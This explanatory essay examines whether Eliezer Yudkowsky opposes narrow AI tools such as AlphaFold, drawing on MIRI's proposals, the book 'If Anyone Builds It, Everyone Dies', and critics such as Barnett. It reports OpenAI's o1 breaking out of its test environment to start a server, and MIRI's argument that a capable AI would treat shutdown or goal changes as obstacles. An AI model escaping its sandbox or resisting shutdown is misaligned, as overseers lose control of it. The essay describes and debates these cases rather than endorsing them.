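# Does Eliezer Yudkowsky oppose all AI, including narrow tools such as AlphaFold?

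## The claim, and the difference between narrow and general AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and researcher who has spent more than twenty years on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). He calls for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large-scale AI development. He objects to building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, but not to narrow scientific tools such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's family of systems for predicting the shapes of proteins. Critics often describe him as an opponent of all AI, which is false as an account of his objections. His proposals, however, would restrict far more than superintelligence. They would stop companies from training new language models, even of a size that was ordinary in 2025, and their effect on scientific tools depends on how they are drafted.

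Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. In September 2025, he and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares told the podcast host Yascha Mounk that the "it" is artificial superintelligence. The book's central claim is that a superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI's governance team, opens with that line and explains the worry behind it. An automated process produces a modern AI's behaviour, rather than engineers writing it by hand, and nobody can yet set the system's goals directly. A system that outclassed people at everything and pursued goals nobody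 had chosen could permanently disempower them.

In the *Resources for Chapter 13* on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares propose a long global ban on advanced AI development. Yudkowsky made much the same demand in TIME magazine in 2023. Put this briefly, their argument is easy to read as a case against all AI. Albergotti (2025) wrote in the Semafor article *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* that the book does not offer building "something else" as an option. Whether that is fair depends on what "something else" includes.

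### Narrow, general-purpose and superintelligent AI

A narrow AI is built for one kind of task and cannot take on unrelated ones. A chess program, for example, cannot answer a question about tax law. People can use a general-purpose AI for many unrelated tasks. The large language models behind ChatGPT and its rivals are a familiar example, since the same model can translate a contract, write software and explain a chemistry problem. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) dates the dramatic advances in narrow AI to the past decade and those in general-purpose AI to the last several years.

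A narrow AI system can be highly capable. Researchers at Google have proposed a scale that rates performance in six steps, from "no AI" to "superhuman", and rates breadth separately. According to the ADM+S Centre's *What is AI superintelligence?*, Deep Blue, the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is a narrow system one step below the top of this scale, and AlphaFold is a narrow system at the superhuman level. A superintelligence would have to be both superhuman in performance and fully general.

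MIRI's *The Problem*, the institute's longer statement of its position, makes the same distinction. It lists protein structure prediction, alongside board games, as a task at which AI surpassed the best human professionals almost as soon as it reached their level, and it does not treat that as a catastrophe. It also discusses Stockfish, the leading chess program, which pursues a goal relentlessly, plans ahead and works around obstacles. MIRI fears all these traits in a superintelligence, but Stockfish is not a superintelligence because its skill is confined to chess. Yudkowsky and Soares also rely on breadth to explain what they mean by "smarter". In *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, on the book's website, they grant that if one sibling composes better music and the other writes better novels, neither is clearly smarter. They think the comparison is no longer hard if one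 sibling is better at two thousand things and the other at one.

On MIRI's account, the danger starts before superintelligence arrives. Scher and colleagues expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at human level across all cognitive domains, to come first. An AGI could do AI research itself, and they think the resulting feedback loop might produce a substantially superhuman system within months or a few years. They therefore designed their proposed agreement to stop progress before anyone builds an AGI able to automate that research. So their objection to superintelligence extends to building more capable general-purpose systems that are not yet superintelligent.

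The other complication is that a narrow subject does not guarantee a narrow system. In *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech*, MIRI considers an AI trained only on medical facts and made better and better at medicine. General intelligence helps with some medical problems, so such a system would eventually become generally smarter. "Medical AI" can mean a program that marks tumours on a scan, or an artificial scientist that reasons about disease, designs experiments and reads the results. The first is clearly narrow but the second may not be, so a person could consistently welcome the first and fear the second.

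### What AlphaFold does

AlphaFold is much closer to the tumour-marking program. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. For decades, experiments were the only reliable way to learn that shape. Typically, biologists made a large quantity of the protein, crystallised it, fired X-rays at it and worked out the shape from the resulting pattern. Ten years ago a single structure would have taken "years and tens of thousands of dollars", the biologist Dustin Updike recalls in Bever (2026), *AlphaFold AI Program Reshapes Research*. A computer can't try every possible fold, because an average protein has roughly 10^300 of them, according to DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, in Hassabis and Manyika (2026), *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*.

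*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. The user supplies the sequence as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, and the program aligns it with the sequences of related proteins. The alignment gives clues about shape because positions that tend to change together over the course of evolution often touch in the folded protein. The network keeps one table for the aligned sequences and another for every pair of amino acids in the chain, and repeatedly uses each to correct the other. It also works on the pairs in groups of three, since the distances among any three points have to form a possible triangle. A second stage turns the tables into a shape by starting with every amino acid at the same point, then shifting and rotating each one. The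 program feeds the result back through the network to refine it further.

AlphaFold outputs coordinates for every atom heavier than hydrogen, with a confidence score for each amino acid's position. In 2020 DeepMind entered it in CASP, a blind contest in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have determined but not yet released. Its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms), while the next best method's was 2.8.

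AlphaFold 2 helped reveal the structure of apolipoprotein B100, the central protein in LDL, the "bad cholesterol" that clogs arteries. Researchers had been unable to determine that structure for decades. Drug designers can now use the protein's complex, cage-like shape in looking for preventive heart treatments, according to *AlphaFold*, DeepMind's own review of the system's first five years (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, 2025). The review also reports that more than 3 million researchers in over 190 countries have used AlphaFold's public database. That database, Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*, held over 260 million predicted structures as of September 2026.

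AlphaFold has many limits, even in structure prediction. Many proteins switch between several shapes as they work, and researchers still struggle to predict those changes or how other molecules will bind, as Randolph reports in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*. Some mutations stop a protein from folding at all, but AlphaFold was not trained to recognise this, according to FEBS Network's *AlphaFold protein structure predictions*. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, extends the method to DNA, RNA and the small molecules that make up most drugs. EMBL-EBI's *What AlphaFold 3 struggles with* reports that it occasionally predicts ordered structure in regions that have none, and that on one benchmark it got the handedness of small molecules wrong 4.4% of the time.

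AlphaFold's narrow range of tasks matters more to the dispute over Yudkowsky. It accepts descriptions of molecules and returns arrangements of atoms. It cannot hold a conversation, write a program, form a plan or choose which disease to work on. In Updike's laboratory, people decide which protein to study, model it in AlphaFold, use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to alter it in living roundworms, and observe the effects.

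### Why AlphaFold became the standard example

AlphaFold is an unusually clear success. DeepMind picked a fifty-year-old problem that had an independent test, and John Moult, the biologist who co-founded the test, said in 2020 that the system had "largely solved" the problem. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. The predictions are free, and the medical uses are easy to explain.

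Both sides of the argument can also cite AlphaFold. People who fear superintelligence can use it as evidence that AI can deliver scientific benefits without superintelligence, while people who fear a halt can point out that one might have prevented it. DeepMind uses neural networks for both AlphaFold and its general-purpose models, and Hassabis and colleagues call AlphaFold the "template" for speeding up all of science. A rule aimed at one line of work could easily cover the other.

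A halt to training would not delete the existing AlphaFold or the work built on it. Randolph reported in August 2026 that DeepMind had dissolved the dedicated AlphaFold team, but the database and prediction server stayed online. Researchers outside the company had already reproduced and extended much of the work. It is harder to say what would happen to the next system of this kind, because someone would have to train it.

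### Training runs and FLOP

A training run is the computation that sets an AI model's internal numbers from data. For AlphaFold, the data were mainly about 150,000 protein structures that biologists had worked out by experiment. The computer repeatedly predicts a structure, measures how far the prediction is from the known one, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. Language models are trained in a similar way on text, and the largest have hundreds of billions or trillions of these numbers. Once training ends, the numbers stay fixed and people can use the model as often as they like, with each use taking a tiny fraction of the computation that training required.

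People usually measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. One operation on decimal numbers, such as a single multiplication, is one FLOP. Scher and colleagues give a figure of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP (a 4 followed by 24 zeros) for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model released in January 2025. A single Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of that period, performs about 990 trillion operations a second at its rated speed, so it would need roughly 130 years to do this. Ten thousand of them would need about five days. Large runs therefore take place in big buildings full of expensive chips. Governments can find and inspect these buildings, so proposals for a halt often set a limit on FLOP.

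The measure's weakness is that it counts the operations a developer used in training, whatever their purpose, so a protein model and a chatbot trained with the same number of operations get the same result.

### Three versions of the claim

People who say that Yudkowsky opposes AI may mean any of three things, and each calls for different evidence.

1. He objects to every AI system, AlphaFold included. This is a claim about his opinions, so his own statements can settle it. A clear endorsement of even one narrow tool would be enough to refute it.

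2. He objects to new general-purpose models, including ones well short of superintelligence. This too is about his opinions, but it is much more plausible, given MIRI's fear that an AGI would quickly lead to something worse. The authors do say, in *Can a technology really be stopped?*, on the book's website, that a ban need not take away today's chatbots. ChatGPT, they write, just "wouldn't change quite so often". That would leave existing models in use and stop their successors.

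3. Whatever he objects to, his policy would stop most AI progress, narrow tools included. This is a claim about the effects of rules, and Yudkowsky's good opinion of AlphaFold cannot answer it. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* advocates limits on how many advanced chips a person may own and a ban on some research, besides the halt to training. Scher and colleagues openly list the loss of beneficial AI capabilities among the costs of their agreement. How much of that loss would fall on tools like AlphaFold depends on where a treaty sets its limits and which exceptions it writes in.

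## What Yudkowsky and Soares say about narrow AI

### The biology exception of 2023

Yudkowsky made his best-known statement on narrow AI in TIME in March 2023. An open letter had just called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, which he thought was far too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with "no exceptions, including for governments or militaries." He guessed that making superhuman AI safe could take thirty years or more.

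Yudkowsky wrote that if he had "infinite freedom to write laws", he "might carve out a single exception" for AI trained "solely to solve problems in biology and biotechnology". Developers could not train it on text from the internet, and they would have to stop training before it started "talking or planning".

The two statements conflict less than they seem to. Both times Yudkowsky rules out exceptions, he names governments and militaries, because he is worried about who would claim the right to train large models. The biology exception is about what kind of system anyone may train.

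Each condition blocks a different route to a dangerous system. The word "solely" excludes general-purpose models, which a company could otherwise market as research assistants because they can do some biology. The ban on internet text keeps a biology system from incidentally learning what people have written about each other, computers and AI. Unlike those two rules, the condition about talking and planning limits how capable the system becomes, because it would apply even if a system trained only on molecular data somehow began to plan. It is also the hardest condition to enforce, since an inspector can read a list of training data, but someone would have to test for planning during training.

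AlphaFold learned from protein data and does not talk or plan, so it meets every condition. Yudkowsky does not name AlphaFold in the passage, and he hedges with "might", but someone who objected to all AI would have no reason to propose the exception.

The exception would matter only for large training runs, since the moratorium would not cover small ones. But Yudkowsky also wanted governments to cap the computing power used in training and to lower the cap as algorithms became more efficient. A biology project small enough to need no exception at the start could need one later.

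Yudkowsky said he would "immediately jettison that proposal" and shut everything down if the exception for biology systems was "remotely complicating the issue". He could give up the exception without thinking those systems dangerous. In the same article he asked governments to treat preventing extinction by AI as a higher priority than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and the loss of some new medicines is small by comparison. An exception also gives negotiators more to argue about and makes cheating easier to hide. The passage is therefore good evidence of what Yudkowsky objects to, but it gives little assurance that he would support letting anyone train AlphaFold's successors.

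### What they said in 2025

MIRI published its fullest statement on medical AI, *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech*, on 15 September 2025, the day before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out. The note has no byline, but its "we" evidently includes Yudkowsky and Soares, because where the text mentions "more than twenty years" of work in the field, a footnote gives ten years for Soares.

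In the note, MIRI considers a single international centre that would use AI to improve the world as much as possible, while every other frontier project stopped. Its short answer is "Shut it down", but it also describes how it would run such a centre if forced to try. A weak AI would read medical papers and translate their facts into a special-purpose language, leaving out information about the people who wrote them. Researchers would train a second AI on those facts alone, and would abandon the project at the first warning sign of the kind that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus already showed routinely in 2024. MIRI thinks this might possibly yield cures for cancer and many diseases of ageing before any such sign appeared. It calls the plan "merely extremely dangerous", as opposed to certain death. It says it could count on one or two hands the people it would trust to run the project, and that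 it "would prefer not to try at all".

MIRI's warning is about "powerful, human-level-or-smarter biomedical AIs", which would be far more capable than a structure predictor, so it need not be a retreat from the 2023 exception. In the same note, MIRI accepts that some systems are "weak and narrow enough to be passively safe", and gives OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as an example of one too weak to kill anybody. AlphaFold is far narrower than GPT-3. MIRI does not say where the danger begins between a structure predictor and an artificial scientist. It offers warning signs, but no boundary that a regulator could write down.

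Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes use wording that is broader than their argument. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call for a ban on "advanced AI development". A few lines later they describe the aim as "stopping AI research and development for as long as we can", which, taken literally, covers AlphaFold.

Soares was more specific in *Nate Soares on Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, a podcast interview about the book. The host, Jim Rutt, asked him what was wrong with giving an AI a goal, as engineers do with a self-driving car. Soares replied that training a car to drive works pretty well, as long as nobody is also trying to make it smart enough for Mathematical Olympiad problems. "Maybe we'll never have a problem with that with self-driving cars," he said. He also discussed AlphaFold at some length, as evidence in two other arguments. Rutt didn't ask whether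 a treaty should allow it, and Soares didn't say.

When Rutt objected that banning AI research sounded like tyranny, Soares compared the ban to the rules on enriching uranium, which he said stop people from building reactors in their basements without banning science. The comparison fits his stated aim of prohibiting one dangerous activity within a larger field, but whether it fits his policy depends on how much of the rest of the field the policy would also prohibit.

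### Why planning and breadth make the difference

The argument begins with training, which rewards a result and leaves the system with whatever habits produced it. Those habits may not match the developers' goal. Soares compares this to human appetite. Evolution in effect trained people to pass on their genes, and a liking for tasty food served that purpose well until people invented Oreo cookies. Similarly, he told Rutt, a self-driving car might come to prefer certain turns or speeds because they usually got passengers home during training.

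In a car this hardly matters, because a car with an odd fondness for left turns has few ways to indulge it.

MIRI argues in *The Problem* that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. An AI running a large engineering project would meet unforeseen obstacles, and it would need the skill to get around them and the persistence to keep going. Soares uses the word "wanting" to mean only this behaviour. For example, he says the chess program Deep Blue "wanted" to keep its queen, in the sense that it defended the queen unless it could trade her for something better. Its programmers wrote it by hand, so they knew it had no human-like desires.

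Deep Blue pursued its goal only on the chessboard, but a system with broad knowledge isn't confined in this way. If it understands people and computers, it can work out that an engineer who is about to change its goal or switch it off is an obstacle like any other, and that more money and computing power would help with nearly any goal. MIRI stresses that this takes no survival instinct, since almost any goal is easier to reach while the system is still running. If the system is also better than people at strategy, persuasion and engineering, they cannot stop it. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that "we tend to die as a side effect" when AIs that do not care about people use the world's resources for their own ends.

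This argument stops applying to AlphaFold at an early step, because AlphaFold doesn't have to manage a project or outwit an opponent. Its training may well have given it strange internal tendencies, but they can only make it predict the wrong positions for atoms.

For narrow systems, the doubtful step is the idea that habits learned on one kind of problem will carry over to others. Soares's main example is o1, a model that OpenAI trained on many mathematics problems and then tested on computer security. In one test, o1 was supposed to break into a server and retrieve some data, but the testers had failed to start the server. The model got out of its test environment, which the programmers had not known was possible, and started the server itself, using a command that also made it output the data. Soares thinks the mathematics training had taught o1 to keep trying and look for shortcuts. But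 o1 was a language model that had already learned a lot about servers. The incident shows persistence carrying over from one subject to another in a general-purpose system, and it gives little reason to expect the same of a network trained only on molecules.

### Why biology might be safer than text

An obvious objection to the biology exception is that biology, too, has plenty of difficult problems. If planning emerges when developers train a system hard enough on such problems, why should biology be safer to train on than text?

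Yudkowsky and Soares's answer depends on what a system has to learn to do well. Soares gave Rutt the example of a doctor's note that records a dose of epinephrine and then what happened to the patient. The doctor only had to watch and write it down. To predict the next words in the note, a language model has to account for what epinephrine is, whether the dose was large and how a body reacts. Predicting text can therefore take more understanding than writing it, and the text on the internet covers nearly everything people do.

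MIRI lists the subjects it thinks make an AI dangerous soonest, including programming, AI research, human psychology and game theory (the mathematics of conflict and cooperation). Language models learn all of these together. Even biology papers contain some of this information, because they mention the wider world and reveal something about the people who wrote them, so MIRI would not train a biology AI on papers directly. AlphaFold's training data largely avoid this problem, because amino acid sequences and atomic coordinates contain almost nothing about the scientists who measured them.

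MIRI admits that this answer has limits. "The facts in medicine are shadows cast by a larger world," it writes, so even an AI confined to them would eventually stop being narrow. MIRI calls everything an AI needs to know a "safety burden", and some burdens are smaller than others. Restricting the subject lets developers go further before the danger starts but does not remove it, which is why Yudkowsky needed his separate condition about talking and planning. MIRI also presents its list as a guess and reports no experiment comparing the two kinds of training. The case for biology is plausible for a system as limited as AlphaFold but gets weaker as the system gets smarter.

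The exception also covers only one danger, an AI that escapes human control. A biology tool that never plans anything could still help someone design a pathogen. Rutt raised the risk of people using AI to make new diseases, and Soares agreed that it was "entirely possible" for humans with weaker technology to cause the catastrophe first. A government could restrict a biological model because of that risk, whatever it thought about superintelligence.

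### Protein folding as evidence

Yudkowsky wrote about protein folding long before AlphaFold existed. In a scenario that Soares dates to about 2006, a superintelligence works out how proteins fold and uses this to design tiny biological machines. It uses those machines to build better ones, until it no longer needs people. Soares says critics found the folding the least believable part. Computer scientists had shown that finding a protein's best possible fold is "NP-hard", which means no known method stays fast as the protein gets longer, and some critics thought even a superintelligence would fail at it.

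Yudkowsky and others replied that nature does not solve the NP-hard problem either. A real protein settles into a shape that is stable enough, and sometimes into a wrong one, as in prion diseases such as mad cow disease. A useful predictor only has to find the shape the protein actually takes. AlphaFold later did this for a great many proteins. (Soares, speaking from memory, dated the breakthrough to 2016 or 2018, but the decisive result came in 2020.) Soares concludes that people should distrust confident claims about what a superintelligence could never do.

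His answer to that objection is right. The rest of the scenario is still untested, and Soares acknowledges that turning knowledge of folding into working machines would take a lot more engineering. Nothing in the argument counts against AlphaFold itself. He does not suggest withholding it, and he thinks that would achieve little, since a superintelligence could solve the folding problem again.

MIRI argues that a general AI system would probably not stay at human level for long, because AI passed the best humans so quickly at protein structure prediction and board games. MIRI's August 2025 version of *The Problem* described AI as "vastly surpassing" human abilities in these fields, but the version now on MIRI's own website says only "surpassing".

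The milder word suits proteins better, because there was no human champion to overtake, only slow experiments and rival programs. In Go, AI clearly overtook humans. In about a year, it went from never having won a match against any professional to never losing one against the strongest. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of the game and could beat everyone within three days.

Rutt suggested to Soares that if a narrow system such as AlphaFold could solve protein folding, an AI well short of superintelligence might solve alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Soares answered that folding is "a very crisp problem where we have a ground truth". Developers can train a system on a million proteins whose shapes they know, have it predict another, and check the answer in a laboratory. Nobody has a stock of solved alignment problems to train on,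 and people could easily accept a wrong solution. That is a good reply to Rutt, but it also weakens MIRI's argument about speed. Much of what a general system would have to master, such as running a company or winning a war, also lacks known answers to train on or check against, so AI's rapid progress in protein prediction is weak evidence of how fast it would pull ahead elsewhere.

### Existing chatbots

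Yudkowsky and Soares have become clearer about existing general-purpose models. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote, "Shut down all the large GPU clusters," meaning the computer farms where companies train their most powerful models. Companies also run chatbots on such clusters, so many chatbots would have gone offline if governments had followed the instruction literally.

By 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares distinguished between using a model and training one. Soares told Rutt that under the treaty he wants, "you can keep running models that exist", provided that inspectors monitor the chips. Developers could also keep training new models up to a fixed size, which might be smaller than the current ones. He compared this to the treaties after the First World War that made navies give up some of their warships. The book's website has an example of such a treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*.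 One aim in its preamble is to preserve "access to the benefits of artificial intelligence systems", and one article lets inspectors limit how chips operate so that they can tell "permitted inference from prohibited training" (inference is the ordinary use of a finished model).

If inspectors cannot be confident that a group of chips is doing only what the treaty allows, the operator must switch those chips off. People could therefore keep their chatbots only while inspectors could verify that the chips running them were not secretly training a new model.

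## Why critics call it opposition to AI as such

It is hard to find a named critic who says outright that Yudkowsky would ban AlphaFold. Some use phrases broad enough to include it, such as "all AI research" or "anti-AI", but most are objecting to the loss of benefits that a halt would cause. In their best argument, they accept that he would spare narrow tools but say this would preserve very little, because general-purpose systems will provide most of those benefits.

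### What the critics say

*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in the American libertarian magazine *Reason*, describes Yudkowsky and Soares's book as a proposal "to effectively outlaw promising AI progress". The reviewer writes that, for them, "all AI research must stop immediately". Taken literally, this means that they object to every AI system, which is wrong. Yudkowsky proposed an exception for biology in 2023, and Soares doesn't object to self-driving cars. The reviewer later describes the target of the ban as "a general purpose technology already delivering significant health and productivity benefits". That objection is about the policy's effects and doesn't depend on the claim that the ban covers all AI research. The reviewer also fears that international bodies would have to enforce the ban by force, putting the whole world on a permanent wartime footing.

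The same review disputes the book's definition of intelligence as predicting the world and steering it. The reviewer thinks a system can easily do one without the other. Google Maps, for example, predicts how long a commute will take but cannot drive the car or clear the traffic. AlphaFold also fits this description, and Yudkowsky and Soares would agree that a system of that kind is harmless. They disagree with the reviewer about language models, which the reviewer also regards as prediction without steering. In the reviewer's view, companies that build AI agents add the planning and goal-setting themselves, using ordinary software that people can understand. This view was already doubtful when OpenAI's o1 got out of its test environment to start a server, and it is even harder to believe of the models of 2026, which choose laboratory software, run it and recover when it fails.

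Matt Parlmer, founder of the machine-tool firm GenFab, came closest to saying that Yudkowsky opposes AI as such. In 2023 he wrote on Twitter about Yudkowsky "and the other hardline anti-AI cultists", according to BusinessWorld's *The aliens have landed, and we created them* (2023). He also argued that shutting down AI research would deprive sick people of possible medical breakthroughs. The label is mistaken, but his argument about sick people is about the effects of a shutdown.

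Other critics use similar words without aiming them at Yudkowsky. In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen compared an "anti-A.I. movement" to the Salem witch trials (Fortune, 2023). He meant everyone who feared for creativity, jobs or humanity, a much larger group than those who want a halt. In *Against Doom & Pause AI*, Gyges attributes to unnamed people the view that the only rational response to AI is to "ban AI completely", for a long time or forever. Gyges thinks AI is roughly a normal science, perhaps more dangerous than physics or biology, and would manage its risks in much the same way as theirs.

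Yudkowsky's own wording encourages the reading that he opposes all AI. He told the New York Times that he would call the book a success if it contributed to "an effective international treaty shutting A.I. down". The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn* sums up his position as "total prohibition". It contrasts this with milder safety measures, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, so the phrase is about how far a treaty should go and has little to do with protein models.

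The forum post *Why Yudkowsky Is Wrong And What He Does Can Be More Dangerous* argues only about the effects of a halt, predicting that it "would throttle advancements in medicine" and might drive AI development underground, where governments could not monitor it. Yudkowsky and Soares concede the first point. They accept that AI could help discover drugs, but think people should give that up if the alternative is extinction.

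The most detailed criticism, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), argues that the theory in Yudkowsky and Soares's book makes no predictions that anyone could test on today's systems. The book cites real incidents, including antisemitic outbursts by the chatbot Grok, as signs that AIs have "alien" drives. Barnett and his co-authors reply that antisemitism is a human failing. They also think developers make AI safer the way engineers made cars and planes safer, by releasing it, watching what goes wrong and fixing it. If so, a halt to new general-purpose models would interrupt the work that makes them safe. This is a serious objection to the policy, but the paper doesn't accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of opposing AI as such, and its argument has no bearing on Yudkowsky's view of narrow tools such as AlphaFold.

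The best-known public argument of autumn 2026 was also about superintelligence. The blogger Scott Alexander, who puts the chance of human extinction from AI between one in five and one in three, started it by challenging the psychologist Steven Pinker to a debate. Pinker argued that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. If he is right, superintelligence as Yudkowsky imagines it may never exist, and a halt would give up useful tools for no benefit. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answered that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that nobody has a good reason to expect progress to stop just short of human level. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, then attacked a well-known scenario in which an AI wipes out humanity with biological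 weapons in 2030.

### Would narrow tools be enough?

Barnett (2026) took up the medical question in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, which argues that delaying AI would lead to more deaths. He posted it in January 2026 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money. He would accept a one-year delay if it lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point, because he thinks nearly a billion people would die in that decade whom faster medical progress might have saved.

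The billion is too high. About 60 million people die each year from all causes, so AI could prevent at most something over 600 million deaths in a decade. The comparison still makes sense with the smaller number, but its result depends on assumptions that Yudkowsky rejects. Barnett thinks extinction by AI is very unlikely and that delay would hardly change the odds. Anyone who shares Yudkowsky's view of the danger will conclude from the same comparison that delay is better.

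In the discussion under the post, Guy Raveh suggested a way to avoid the choice. He wrote that most scientific advances from AI so far seemed to have come from "biological applications like AlphaFold", which are distinct from the language models that worry people. He reasoned that developers could, at least in theory, speed up beneficial tools while slowing down language models. This is similar to Yudkowsky's biology exception.

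Barnett disagreed. He expects AlphaFold to have "a much smaller effect on human health and wellbeing" than general-purpose agents that can do many kinds of human work. A medical discovery helps patients only if other people can develop, manufacture and deliver it. His example is the MRI scanner, whose magnets need liquid helium. Spending more on medical research in 1925 would not have put scanners in hospitals, because nobody could yet liquefy helium on a large scale, and medical research alone would not have built the plants. For the same reason, he predicts that better medical AI alone would not cure cancer, prevent Alzheimer's disease or reverse ageing.

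He also argued that the agents that would speed up technology the most are the ones people fear, because the ability to do almost anything makes them both useful and dangerous. "You can't eliminate the danger without making them less useful," he wrote. If he is right, an exception for narrow tools protects the least important part of AI.

Barnett and MIRI agree that more useful AI tends to be more dangerous, but they disagree about how great the danger is. In its note on medicine, MIRI writes that even an AI trained only on medicine and physics would need "reasonably general prediction and steering capabilities" to do well. It also admits that a cautious project might never become capable enough "to move the needle on medical research".

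The MRI example also counts against Barnett. If medicine depends on helium plants, factories and hospitals, then a digital agent faces the same obstacles as AlphaFold. His argument works only if general-purpose agents can get that physical work done much faster than people using narrow tools would. Neither he nor Raveh offered figures on this, so the evidence has to come from what the two kinds of system have done so far.

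### What each kind of system has delivered

AlphaFold's record supports what Raveh says about the past, but its contribution to medicine comes early in drug development. A structure such as that of the "bad cholesterol" protein gives drug designers a target. Researchers still have to find a molecule that works and test it in patients.

Newer narrow models help with the next step, designing the molecule. Many modern medicines work by attaching to a target protein and blocking or activating it. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes work on minibinders, small proteins that bind tightly to a chosen target. Protein engineers used to need months of computing and screening for each target. Specialised models have made this much faster by proposing new proteins and ranking them by how likely they are to bind. Experts still typically spend days or weeks choosing the programs, passing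 results between them and dealing with failures.

General-purpose models have begun to take over that work. Anthropic reported in 2026 that a version of its Claude model had sped up parts of drug design about tenfold, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. Without human help, the model matched or beat skilled people at tasks such as choosing where on a target a drug should bind and running the protein design tools. The technology site DIGIT reported that Claude Science, Anthropic's product for laboratories, connects to narrow models including Boltz-2 and OpenFold3. Both predict molecular structures, much as AlphaFold 3 does.

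In drug design, at least, the two kinds of system now work together, with Claude deciding what to run and the narrow models making the predictions. Without systems like Claude, human experts could still use the same method, but they would have to coordinate the work themselves again, which would be a good deal slower. Under the halt that Soares describes, they might even keep the existing Claude, though not its successors. The claim that "sparing narrow tools spares little" is therefore too strong for drug design in 2026, though it could become true if later models improve enough.

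Barnett's claim that usefulness and danger go together also has some support here. Anthropic's safeguards redirect some requests from its Claude Fable 5 model to another model, Opus 4.8. Pharmaphorum reported that one critic joked that Fable 5 became "a bit dumb" when someone asked about AI for Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic said that Fable 5 had answered 95% of cases in its tests without redirecting them, and that the company was working to reduce false alarms. AlphaFold doesn't need safeguards against questions about AI research because it cannot answer them.

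Raveh's generalisation already looks outdated outside biology. Alexander mentions that an internal OpenAI model, which was not a narrow tool, solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

### The enzyme that Claude agents found

In September 2026 Anthropic announced what looked like the clearest case yet of a general-purpose system making a biological discovery. About 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an unusual pattern in the genetic code of viruses. The pattern suggested a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, which bacteria use to defend themselves against viruses. According to *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026), nobody yet knew in early October what the new system did.

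Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputed the credit. He told Hunt that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by the Copenhagen team, which had shared that work with Claude. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the agents more than the company suggested. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported Anthropic's reply that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

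The dispute matters to Barnett's argument, which depends on agents that can replace researchers. If the agents chose where to look, they did what people do in Updike's laboratory, where AlphaFold only models the protein that somebody has picked. But if Anthropic's biologists steered them closely, Claude was a very fast assistant. Mestre's objection does not refute the finding, and even on his account a general-purpose system did a large search in less than a day, though human researchers had apparently made the same finding.

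In either case the discovery is a long way from a treatment. Researchers first noticed the repeated DNA sequences now called CRISPR in 1987, and regulators approved the first medicine based on them in 2023. Much of that time was spent finding out what the sequences were for, which AI might speed up, but much was also spent on laboratory work and clinical trials. Anthropic has not explained how it would handle that stage. When it presented its drug programme in 2026, it did not say what it would do with any promising candidates, according to the trade magazine R&D World. Lotte Bjerre Knudsen of Novo Nordisk was on stage at the same event. She had spent more than thirty years helping to turn the biology of one gut hormone into the drugs Ozempic and Wegovy.

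### What people mean by AI for medicine

AI companies now mean much more by "AI for medicine" than predicting the shapes of molecules. Jonah Cool of Anthropic called AlphaFold's achievement "incredible" in an interview with Fortune (2026), but said his company was doing something different by putting AI agents into scientists' daily work at every stage of research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has told investors that AI could cure cancer within a decade. Constantin (2026) reported in *Can AI cure cancer?* that Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, and a number of doctors called that timetable impossible.

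Lauterbach may well be right about the date, but Amodei's promise shows what the critics think a halt would put at risk. Amodei is relying on continued improvement in general-purpose models, which Yudkowsky wants companies to stop training. A person can therefore sincerely admire AlphaFold, and even want more systems like it, while opposing most of what Anthropic means by AI for medicine. Critics are wrong to say that Yudkowsky opposes all AI, but they are right that his support for narrow tools leaves out the systems on which the largest medical promises now depend.

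## What the proposed treaties would do to systems like AlphaFold

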